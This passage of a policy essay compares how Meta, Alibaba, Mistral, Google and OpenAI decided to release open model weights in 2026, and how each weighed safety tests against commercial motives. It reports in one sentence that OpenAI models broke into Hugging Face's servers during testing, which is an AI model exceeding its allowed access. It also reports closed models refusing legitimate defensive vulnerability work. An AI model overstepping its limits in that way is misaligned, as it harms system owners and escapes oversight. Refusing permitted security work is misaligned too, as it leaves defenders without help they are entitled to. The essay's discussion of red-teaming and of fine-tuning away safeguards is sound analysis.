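- It must repeat its hacking tests on a fine-tuned model.
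- It must update its published safety report when a closed model becomes an open one and this materially changes the earlier assessment of risk.

These rules are sensible, and demanding for a model like Muse Spark. A high-risk model needs safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate, and for an open release those safeguards must still work after an attacker retrains the model. The framework's example of a passing score for refusals is at least 80% on BioTIER, and at least 40% when the tester uses common tricks. Muse Spark's complete system easily exceeded 80% on the first test. But a refusal score from before fine-tuning is weak evidence of how the model will behave afterwards, and Meta gives no equivalent passing score for a model that somebody has tried to retrain.

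By October Meta was citing a third document, the Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta says that it evaluated the model for the most severe risks under this framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta does not say in the announcement what the thresholds are, whether they differ from those of April, or whether they depend on the model's size.

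### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

The promise to open Muse Spark came with Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which runs to more than 6,000 words. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, the essay's main claim is that many people should have advanced AI, rather than a small group of companies or governments controlling it. Zuckerberg contrasted Meta, which he said was building AI for individuals, with laboratories that sell controlled access to companies and governments.

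Zuckerberg, quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, called open models a "positive and important force" that gives people more power and prevents centralisation, which he considers bad for both safety and the economy. He thought it would be a mistake to restrict the existing open models. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the new laboratory was running.

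If a company keeps its strongest model closed, fewer strangers can misuse it, but the company gains power over everyone who depends on it. This is a real objection to the safety case for closed models. Someone who worries more about a few powerful owners than about many weak attackers should prefer wide distribution, even if it causes some additional misuse. The argument is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a single successful group could kill a great many people, and giving everyone else the same model would do little to protect them.

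The essay also served Meta's interests. Ars Technica notes that it set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the US government for help against rivals that distil their models on a large scale. The article's headline calls the announcements another reboot of a struggling strategy. Meta had gone from open models to closed ones and partly back in little more than a year, so readers had some reason to doubt that this position would last.

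Another difficulty is the word "some". If it is dangerous for a few companies to control the strongest AI, that is a reason to open the strongest models, but Meta opened a weaker one. Kitson points out the same tension in Zuckerberg's later suggestion on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta was by then keeping Muse Wonder closed. Zuckerberg could reply that a good open model limits the power of closed ones even if it is somewhat behind them. That is plausible, but it is a more modest claim than the essay's title makes.

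### What could have justified the October release

The one specific change Meta describes in its announcement of Muse Spark Open is additional safety post-training, which it says it added because open weights have "their own considerations." According to Riley, the purpose was to keep the model safe without the guardrails of Meta's own services.

More training could make up for some of the protection lost without the servers, but it is less clear that it solves the problem of fine-tuning. Meta expected people to fine-tune the model and made it easier. On the day of the release, PyTorch announced support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. To settle the matter, someone would have to test whether the model can help with a weapon after a competent attacker has retrained it. In its announcement, Meta says the results show strong safeguards but gives no figures.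 It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be available soon.

Meta published the weights before the full report. The April framework called for such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which leaves room for delay. The delay matters more for open weights, because Meta can't recall them if outside readers find a gap in the tests. Unsloth, which publishes models in formats for home computers, has already released a converted version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

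Little suggests that version 1.2 was less dangerous, though that would also explain the decision. Meta reported that version 1.1 beat the original on benchmarks in various areas. In June, Meta (2026) assessed a variant called Muse Spark Contemplating, again could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and again relied on the safeguards it had built for Muse Spark. Meta could have removed dangerous knowledge from the October model in particular, but its announcement does not mention this.

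Hacking may be the area where the risk had grown. In April Meta relied on Muse Spark's weakness at long, independent tasks to rate its cyber risk as moderate or lower. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open for such tasks, including complex software engineering. Skill at ordinary programming overlaps enough with skill at breaking into computers that the April rating cannot simply be applied to Muse Spark Open.

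The thresholds could have changed between the April framework and the one Meta cited in October. The new name alone does not show that they did, and the announcement does not compare the two frameworks.

The remaining possible reason for the change is competition from rival models. By October the strongest open models were Chinese. In Meta's own table, Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, with GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 in between. Muse Spark Open came first on a test of choosing and using software tools. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) calls it the strongest American open model by some margin, and says that without it and another new American model, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

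These comparisons make it unlikely that Muse Spark Open added much general capability that wasn't already available. They do not measure help with weapons, for which Meta's April comparison is more relevant. In that comparison, one open model was already roughly level with Muse Spark, and there is no reason to think open models have become worse since.

It is unclear whether Meta's rules let it count rivals' open models in favour of a release. The April framework covers only disasters that nobody could cause without general-purpose AI, so a rival's model makes no difference to that test. But the framework also defines an "uplift study" as a comparison with people who already have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. By that comparison, each strong open model a rival publishes makes Meta's next release look safer. In the October announcement, Meta mentions rival models only as competitors,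 not as a safety reason for the release.

The order of events suggests that strategy mattered at least as much as test results. Meta launched version 1.2 in August and promised that month to open it, but announced only in October that the model had met the thresholds. It may have finished the important tests before making the promise. If not, it made a public commitment without knowing whether the model would pass, and may have spent the nine weeks getting it to pass.

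Wang's remark about security and performance suggests the same, but he was describing a general policy in October, not explaining why Meta had closed Muse Spark in April, and by "security" he may have meant something other than the danger of weapons. According to Kitson, Meta still wants to offer good open alternatives. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this, because he wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States.

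Under a policy of closing the most advanced model, whether a model is closed depends on its rank among Meta's own products. Muse Spark ranked highest in April, and Meta opened a version of it three days after launching Muse Wonder. A danger threshold would not normally work this way, because a model remains just as able to help with a weapon after its developer has built a better model. Meta could still defend the policy on safety grounds if it used the delay to let defences improve and to study how people misused the closed version. The report it has promised on Muse Spark Open would be the natural place to show this.

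## Alibaba's Max models and Mistral's large models

Alibaba and Mistral both spent long periods selling their best models through an API while releasing the weights of smaller ones, and each released the weights of a very large model in the second half of 2026. Meta had published a danger rating for its closed Muse Spark, but there is no sign that Alibaba or Mistral ever called a closed model too dangerous to release. For several months, Mistral's largest model was open while a mid-sized one was closed.

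### Nineteen months of closed Max models

Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud company, launched Qwen in 2023 and has opened many of its models. But *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) describes the Max line as a closed flagship that customers could reach only through an API. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the start of the line to January 2025.

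| Max model | Date | Total parameters | Largest general-purpose open model beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | not published | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 1 trillion | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April 2026 | not published | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in its own generation, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B overall |
| Qwen3.7-Max | between April and July 2026 | not published | the same two models, both from earlier generations |
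| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Qwen3.8-Max itself |

In longer names such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, "235B" means the model has 235 billion parameters in total, and "A22B" means that 22 billion of them are active for each token.

Among the closed models, only Qwen3-Max has a known size. It had more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B-A22B, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Yet according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, also from DeepLearning.AI, it scored just behind that open model on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by Artificial Analysis. Alibaba hadn't yet released a version of Qwen3-Max trained to reason at length before answering, which may partly explain the lower score. The index also doesn't test for dangerous capabilities. But anyone could download a model about as capable overall as the one Alibaba was withholding, so it is hard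 to see how keeping Qwen3-Max closed protected the public.

Alibaba did not disclose the size or architecture of Qwen3.7-Max. It was probably the largest model of its generation, as the name suggests, but outsiders can't check this.

### The April 2026 model was not the first closed flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on 20 April 2026, according to Machine Herald's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Topping Six Coding Benchmarks* (2026). Some of the press treated this as Alibaba's turn away from openness. For instance, crypto.news called it "a noticeable change in direction" and contrasted it with earlier Qwen models, which had become popular because people could download them.

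But Alibaba had kept its Max models closed for the previous fifteen months. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an earlier DeepLearning.AI article, dates the start of the closed top tier to late 2025, which is too late according to the publisher's later account.

The press was right about a change in the spring, but it was mostly below the top tier. Alibaba had released the weights of a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, and NVIDIA has published a compressed version of it. The open Qwen3.6 models in the DeepLearning.AI article have only 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. Alibaba also kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed and began charging for Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool. Developers who relied on free Qwen models would have noticed these changes far more than another closed Max model.

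DeepLearning.AI infers that Alibaba wanted its best models to bring in revenue, even if this meant fewer people used them. The article also connects the change with turnover in the Qwen team's leadership. This reading is sensible, but Alibaba does not seem to have publicly explained why it kept the Max models closed.

### Opening Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July 2026 and claimed that it was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the company had not yet published benchmarks or weights. In its launch statement of 3 August, Alibaba offered the model through its API and said it would release the weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026). It published them on about 13 August.

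The model card, the page that accompanies the download, describes this as the first open release of a Max-class model. The Qwen team also makes clear on the card that the download and the paid product differ. The open version:

- reads only text, while the API version also accepts images and video;
- always reasons before it answers, while API customers can turn this off;
- handles about 262,000 tokens of text at once unless the user extends it, while the API version handles a million by default;
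- comes without Alibaba's built-in tools.

The missing features give businesses a reason to pay for the API, which Alibaba recommends on the same page. None of these differences looks like a safety measure. At about the same time, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its full capabilities, including vision, so it evidently did not consider image input dangerous in itself.

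Max also has a stricter licence. Qwen3.8-27B uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The Max licence resembles the MIT licence, which is also permissive, but anyone whose product passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model, or coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence if that revenue exceeds $50 million a year. These thresholds affect large cloud companies and successful software firms, many of which compete with Alibaba.

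Qwen3.8-Max, the model Alibaba was giving away, was much better than Qwen3.7-Max, which it had kept closed in the spring. In Alibaba's own comparison, Qwen3.8-Max scored higher on all 31 benchmarks. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, the score rose from 21.6 to 56.6. Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 47 to 58 on its Intelligence Index. That put Qwen3.8-Max second among open models, behind Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was already open and scored 60.

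Alibaba's list of benchmarks includes no test of help with weapons or hacking. Its launch statement doesn't discuss safety, and DeepLearning.AI noted at the time that Alibaba had not published a technical report. Alibaba may have tested the model privately. If it did, outsiders don't know what it looked for or what result would have stopped the release.

### Why Alibaba opened it

The launch statement gives no reason for releasing the weights. On the model card, the Qwen team mentions the "widespread community adoption" of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. That explains why people might welcome an open-weight Max model, but not why Alibaba had kept all the earlier ones closed.

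The more specific explanations come from the press. Lv's explanation is that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek had won market share with cheap open models, and that Alibaba valued influence over the software built on AI agents more than the profits of a closed API. In *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Zhang (2026) presents the release as a way to reduce costs and remove barriers for developers.

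Alibaba still sold access to the model for $6 per million output tokens, compared with $7.50 for Qwen3.7-Max and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Few customers could run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters themselves, so most would still pay a provider to run it. Alibaba was well placed to be that provider, and its licence requires its largest rivals to negotiate first.

Alibaba kept opening models afterwards, releasing the weights of the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash in late August, according to DoNews' *Qwen3.8-Max*. This is some evidence that Alibaba had changed its policy rather than made an exception, but the main test will be whether it opens its next Max model.

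### Mistral's changing terms

Mistral is a much smaller company than Alibaba. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, and it became known for its open models, beginning with Mistral 7B. It soon began to withhold some models, on terms that varied between releases.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Medium | not published | Weights only on request |
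| February 2024 | Large | not published | Closed |
| July 2024 | Large 2 | 123 billion | Open weights for research and non-commercial use |
| May 2025 | Medium 3 | not published | Closed, but customers could host it themselves |
| December 2025 | Large 3 | 675 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | Open weights, with an exception for high-revenue companies |
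| October 2026 | Large 4 | 1 trillion | Open weights, with an exception for hosting companies |

Mistral (2023) calls the first Mistral Medium an "enterprise grade model" in the model's documentation and invites companies to get in touch for the weights.

Mistral released Large 2 the day after Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. According to Willison's *Mistral Large 2*, anyone could download Large 2 for research, but commercial users had to go through Mistral's paid API. A licence like this protects sales but does very little to prevent misuse, so it would have been a poor response if Mistral had thought the model dangerous.

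Medium 3 is harder to interpret because Mistral kept its weights from the public but let customers run the model on their own hardware. Willison (2025) explains in *Medium is the new large* that they could do this with as few as four GPUs. This arrangement has some safety value, since a customer with a contract is less likely to misuse a model than an anonymous stranger is. But Mistral could not monitor use on customers' servers as it could on its own API.

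In the same announcement, Mistral hinted that it would soon open something "large", and said that its closed Medium 3 was already far better than Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick.

About seven months later, in December 2025, Mistral (2025) published Large 3, which it called its most capable model to date, under Apache 2.0, and released small models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same terms. It did not open a Medium model until the following April. For nearly five months, a company could freely build a business on Mistral's largest model but had to pay for Medium 3. Medium 3's launch price for output ($2 per million tokens) was also higher than Large 3's ($1.50). This makes more sense if Medium was the product that Mistral expected businesses to buy, and is very difficult to explain by the danger of large models.

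Mistral gave general reasons for opening Large 3. It wrote that openness empowers developers and "puts AI in people's hands", and that the future of AI should rest on transparency, accessibility and collective progress. On the same page, Mistral advertises a paid service that adapts its models to a customer's needs. Earlier that year, Fortune (2025) reported that business customers paid for a platform with open and closed models, along with tools for adapting and running them. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said revenue had grown 25-fold in a year but did not give the starting figure.

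Mistral opened the weights of Medium 3.5 but tightened the licence. Mistral (2026) lists it as an open-weight model under a "Modified MIT license", and The Decoder describes the exception for high-revenue companies as a break from Mistral's use of Apache 2.0. Mistral had already used a licence of the same name for Devstral 2, a coding model. That earlier licence, Mistral's *Modified MIT License*, grants no rights to any business with global revenue above $20 million a month.

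### The Miqu leak

In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and someone posted a link to it on the message board 4chan. In most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, and in some it beat Mistral's closed Medium model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

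Some people guessed that Mistral itself had leaked the model. Within days Mensch confirmed that the model was Mistral's, but blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". VentureBeat quotes him as saying that Mistral had made the model quickly, by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so it could start working with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning compressed to run on cheaper hardware, and carried a watermark.

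Mistral doesn't appear to have asked Hugging Face to remove the file. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". A company that had kept the weights private for fear of misuse would probably have reacted more strongly. But the model was old by Mistral's standards and copies were already spreading, so a demand to remove it would have achieved little. The relaxed response is therefore limited evidence of how Mistral would react to a leak of its best model.

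The leak also shows a weakness in the arrangement Mistral later used for Medium 3. Employees of any customer that holds a copy of the weights could upload it. A watermark may help the developer identify the customer responsible, but it can't undo the leak. That small risk may be acceptable to a company worried about lost sales, but one worried about a biological weapon should be much less willing to hand out copies.

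### Three weeks of testing for Large 4

On 6 October 2026, Mistral launched a public preview of Large 4 through its API and promised the weights by the end of the month. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, gives the planned date as 27 October. Mistral published the weights on 29 October.

This is the only case in which either company gave a safety-related reason for withholding weights. Mistral said in its preview announcement that it would be "red-teaming" the model until the release, which means having people attack it or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses. The testers were cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities. They had the same model as everyone else, but with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, so they could see more of what it might do for a hacker.

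This is a good way to test a model, as is Meta's use of a helpful-only Muse Spark, and it resembles the restricted sharing that OpenAI tried with GPT-2. But the public knows little about how Mistral did it. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the early testers only as governments and enterprises, and there is no public list of what the red-teamers tried or found.

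The work that Mistral does describe was largely about usefulness. In its announcement of the open weights, Mistral says it worked with security vendors to test how well Large 4 could reproduce and patch software vulnerabilities. It quotes the consulting firm Booz Allen, which found that the model detected vulnerabilities about as well as other leading models. Mistral does not describe any testing for chemical or biological weapons, the area in which Meta rated Muse Spark high risk.

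Mistral also used the three weeks to finish the model. Franzen reports that Mistral planned from the start to continue reinforcement learning during the preview, before releasing a final version. The delay would therefore have been useful even without concerns about misuse. Mistral announced the release before it had the test results. It could presumably have cancelled after a very bad result, but it did not say in advance what result would be bad enough.

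### What Mistral changed before the release

The extra training mainly improved Large 4's performance, raising its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. Mistral added low and medium reasoning settings because early testers wanted more control over the length of the model's reasoning.

The measured change in safety was small. Mistral tested the preview and the released version on harmful requests about hacking, taken from three public collections. The preview refused about 95% of them and the released version 96.6%.

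| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

Mistral says this is the highest rate it has measured among open models, and it deserves credit for not ignoring refusals. But its figures don't cover how Large 4 behaves after somebody has trained the refusals away. Vetted testers needed Mistral's permission to use the model with less moderation, whereas since 29 October anyone with enough hardware has been able to run it with no moderation on the server.

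Mistral doesn't seem to have reduced the model's hacking ability. The preview solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, far more than Muse Spark solved in Meta's April tests and level with the closed Claude Opus 4.6. Mistral and Meta may have run the test differently, but the result suggests that by autumn anyone could download, for free, a model with hacking skills similar to those of a leading closed model in the spring.

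Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that Mistral admitted it had seen, since the preview, that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier. Mistral said it would tighten the safeguards in the coming months. People who run the weights themselves get such improvements only if they install new versions, as Cornelißen points out, and an attacker has no reason to install one. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, translates as "a neural network for defence that can be used for attacks".

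Large 4 scored 51% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, reproduces and fixes vulnerabilities. In Mistral's own chart, two Chinese open models scored higher, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56%. These scores undercut the claim by Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, that Large 4 was the best open model for cyber. They also make the release easier to defend, because hackers already had capable open models.

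### Mistral's case for opening Large 4

Mistral argues that closed models can be a security risk. Defenders often have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and closed models may refuse to help because the request looks like an attack. According to Mistral, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero on one test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities because they refused the task. The preview of Large 4 scored 82% on the same test.

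In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but the models refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports this alongside Stock's view that defenders need open models.

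Stock also argues that open weights protect customers from losing access to a model. In June a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Stock said that business continuity was the top request from customers in regulated industries, and that "it's impossible to cut off access" once the weights are public. That is an advantage for a European bank, but it also worries people because nobody can cut off criminals' access either.

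The argument about defenders is a good reason to give them capable models, but publishing the weights is only one way to do that. Mistral had just spent three weeks giving vetted organisations a less restricted version without publishing anything, and it could have continued. Its best answer is that vetted customers still depend on Mistral, and small organisations might never get through the vetting. How much this matters depends on whether defenders gain more from an open model than attackers do, and none of the tests Mistral describes measured that.

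The licence is more clearly commercial. Cornelißen explains that most people can use and change Large 4, and sell products built on it, for free. The exception is companies that sell "model as a service", meaning that outsiders can send requests to the hosted model and largely control the input. These companies need Mistral's permission for any commercial use of Large 4, whatever their revenue. By Cornelißen's account, the licence places no other conditions on ordinary products. It therefore mainly restricts the companies most likely to compete with Mistral's API.

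By the time of the release, Mistral had also roughly halved the API price, from $4.18 to $2.10 per million output tokens. It now directs Medium 3.5 users to Large 4, on which it plans to build specialised models. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, suggested to Franzen that larger models would follow, but their release terms are not yet known.

### Reading motive from the order of events

Alibaba's and Mistral's release decisions fit a commercial explanation better than a safety one. Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, then within months opened a successor that was better at everything Alibaba measured. If it had closed its Max models because they were dangerous, it should have become more reluctant to open them as they improved. Mistral opened Large 3 while Medium 3 was closed, and it advertised Large 4's skill in cybersecurity as a reason to download the model. Both companies also faced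 strong open competitors.

Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max soon after Moonshot opened Kimi K3, which looks like a response to a competitor. It could also reflect concern about marginal risk, because Qwen3.8-Max added less danger once people could already download a slightly better model. Alibaba hasn't said that it reasoned this way, and its silence on safety makes that unlikely, but the timing fits both explanations.

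The release dates also do not show when Alibaba decided to open the model. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 only days after Kimi K3 became available, too short a time to train a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. At most, Kimi K3 could have influenced what Alibaba did with a model it had already built. Alibaba may equally have decided to open it months earlier, perhaps because the Qwen team's leadership changed.

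The commercial explanation has its own weakness, because it fits almost any decision. Wanting sales explains closing a model and wanting users explains opening one, so the explanation would have fit just as well if Alibaba had kept Qwen3.8-Max closed.

The details of the releases are better evidence of the companies' motives than the timing is. Alibaba left out features that paying customers want, and both companies wrote licences that restrict rival hosts. A company worried mainly about misuse would have had little reason to do either.

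A company's choice when safety and commercial interests conflicted would be even more informative. Mistral came closest to such a choice in October. It knew that Large 4 could help attackers, and it had promised customers the weights by the end of the month. It published them two days after the planned date and postponed further work on the safeguards.

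## Gemma beside Gemini, and gpt-oss beside GPT

Google and OpenAI give away models under one name (Gemma and gpt-oss) and sell better ones under another (Gemini and GPT). The largest Gemma has 31 billion parameters and the largest gpt-oss has 117 billion, which makes both far smaller than the open-weight models that Alibaba, Meta and Mistral released in 2026. Google and OpenAI describe these sizes mainly in terms of the hardware their users own. Users' hardware explains why small models are useful, but it doesn't explain why the companies keep the bigger ones closed.

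### The Gemma generations

Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024 and has raised the size limit only slightly since the second generation.

| Generation | Date | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | February 2024 | 2, 7 | Google's own |
| Gemma 2 | Mid-2024 | 2, 9, 27 | Google's own |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | Google's own |
| Gemma 4 | April to June 2026 | 2.3, 4.5, 12, 26, 31 | Apache 2.0 |

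The two smallest Gemma 4 sizes are "effective" parameter counts. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the smallest model has 5.1 billion parameters in total, but many of them sit in large tables used only for quick lookups. The 26-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts with 3.8 billion active parameters. Google launched four of the sizes in April, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced the fifth in June as a model for laptops.

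Gemma's licence has changed more than its model sizes. In 2024 Google called Gemma an "open model" and avoided the term "open source", partly because Gemma's terms restricted how people could use it, according to Fortune (2024). Unlike Meta's terms for Llama 2, they did not shut out large competitors. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reports that Gemma 4 is the first generation under Apache 2.0. Google presented the change as a response to feedback from developers. The change probably made little difference to safety, since licences do little to prevent misuse.

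Gemma's abilities have grown much faster than its size. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the 31-billion-parameter model a score of 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 89.2% on a 2026 mathematics competition. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 42.4% and 20.8%. Part of the gain comes from letting the new model reason before it answers, which Gemma 3 did not do. Even so, the smallest Gemma 4 roughly matches the largest Gemma 3. If Google limited Gemma's parameters to restrict what the public could do with it, the limit hasn't worked.

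### What Google means by Gemini's research and technology

Google says it built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3. The phrase goes back to the subtitle of the first technical report, *Gemma* (2024). The acknowledgements in that report include Gemini's safety, infrastructure and evaluation teams. The phrase could mean anything from shared staff to a smaller copy of Gemini, but the documents on Gemma 4 narrow the possibilities.

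Google used its Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data for Gemma 4, but Gemma 4 is not a smaller copy of Gemini. Google disclosed the synthetic data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), filed under European Union rules, and stated there that Gemma 4 is neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. Gemma and Gemini also share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a system that keeps training running when some chips fail.

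Google often distils Gemma's capabilities from more advanced Gemini models, according to the summary of *Google Gemma and Open Source AI Models*, a conference talk by Clément Farabet of Google DeepMind.

The public summary is not very detailed. AIAL, a research group that grades these filings, gives it a C for transparency in *Gemma 4* (2026) and notes that it barely differs from the summary for Gemini 3 Pro. The summary does not disclose how much of the training data came from Gemini or what that data covered. Readers would need both facts to judge whether the data carried any dangerous knowledge.

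### Is Gemini the largest Gemma?

If a family means models built from shared methods and data, Gemini and Gemma belong to one family, and Google keeps its upper tiers closed. The two lines are connected even at their smallest models. In its launch post, *Gemma 4*, Google invites Android developers to build with the small Gemma models now so that their apps will work with Gemini Nano 4, the next version of its closed model for phones.

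Google divided its open and closed models by product, not strictly by size, since Gemini has small models too. In February 2024, Gemini Nano had 1.8 billion parameters, fewer than either Gemma model, and Google kept it proprietary. It is hard to see how danger could explain closing a 1.8-billion-parameter model while releasing the weights of one with 7 billion.

Google also trained Gemma 4 separately from Gemini. If the two lines are separate families, Gemini is not an example of a family's largest model being kept closed.

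Whether Gemma and Gemini count as one family affects what outsiders can reasonably expect. Because Max was part of the Qwen line, Alibaba's customers could ask when its weights would be released. Nobody has the same reason to expect Gemini's weights, so Google is under less pressure to explain why it withholds them. The distinction also affects which safety tests count, because results for Gemini don't necessarily apply to Gemma.

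Whether keeping Gemini closed protects anyone depends on what Gemini can do that Gemma can't and how much of that ability passes to Gemma in training. The name matters very little. Google has not published parameter counts for the larger Gemini models, so outsiders can't say how many times bigger than Gemma they are.

The gap in everyday usefulness may be modest. On the Arena leaderboard, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma scored 1451 in June 2026, and the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 1508. Under Arena's rating system, that difference means people would prefer Claude's answer about 58% of the time. These votes measure which answers people like, so the gap could be far larger on the long technical tasks an attacker would need.

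### What Google reports about Gemma's dangers

In the technical report, the Gemma Team says that Gemma 4 went through the same rigorous safety evaluations as the Gemini models. The team reports results for content safety, or whether the model produces material forbidden by Google's policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment, and dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide. It ran the tests without external safety filters, which is the right choice for open weights. It found few violations at any model size and large improvements over Gemma 3.

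These tests do not measure dangerous capabilities or how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it. The report gives no results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or for hacking. Its only reference to severe risks is a sentence in which the team says it upheld the commitments in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The safety section of the model card covers the same material and also has no such results.

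Google has published more about its closed model than its open one. Google DeepMind issued a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, with a section on cyber risk. The company's researchers worked with experts to study real high-impact cyberattacks, estimated the cost of each step, and asked how far AI could reduce it. Google doesn't seem to have published an equivalent report for Gemma 4.

Google could defend this difference by arguing that Gemini is the more capable line, so if Gemini 3 Pro falls short of a dangerous threshold, Gemma 4 very probably does too. Google does not make this argument in the Gemma report. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because anyone can fine-tune Gemma's weights without restriction, which nobody outside Google can do with Gemini's.

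### Open weights in Google's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses open weights. The company published this version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026, about two weeks after Gemma 4's launch. It centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could create a risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. A model reaches one such level if it can give people with limited resources enough help with a weapon to increase the expected harm on a severe scale.

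Google sets two conditions for releasing a model that has reached one of the levels for misuse.

1. Safeguards such as safety training, monitoring and account bans must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.
2. The weights must be secure enough against theft, or Google must judge that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

The framework therefore allows Google, in principle, to release the weights of a model that has reached a critical level. But the exception replaces only the second condition. The first is difficult for an open model to meet because, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards. Google DeepMind does not explain how it would weigh the benefits against the risks.

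Google may also consider what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker protections, Google can treat its own release as adding little risk. Meta's April framework left this unclear, but Google's makes the third premise of the safety case, that no equally capable open model exists, part of the decision.

The framework sets no limit on parameter count. Google DeepMind considers several characteristics, including size, provenance and performance on general benchmarks, when deciding whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

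It is unclear whether Gemma needs the full assessment. The framework covers "frontier AI models", which it defines as having general capabilities that approach or exceed those of Google's other models. A model well behind Gemini may fall outside this definition, and Google says only that it may check whether such a model needs the full assessment. The framework also treats two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Gemma 4 had its own training run, so Google's assessment of Gemini does not formally cover Gemma 4, even though Gemini helped to train it.

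An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but objects that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. This objection applies especially to open weights, because the exception depends entirely on a judgment that Google does not have to publish.

### The two gpt-oss models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Hugging Face introduced them to developers the same day in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Both are mixture-of-experts models under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and the smaller has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active.

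OpenAI compressed most of the gpt-oss weights to about four bits each, so the larger model can run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

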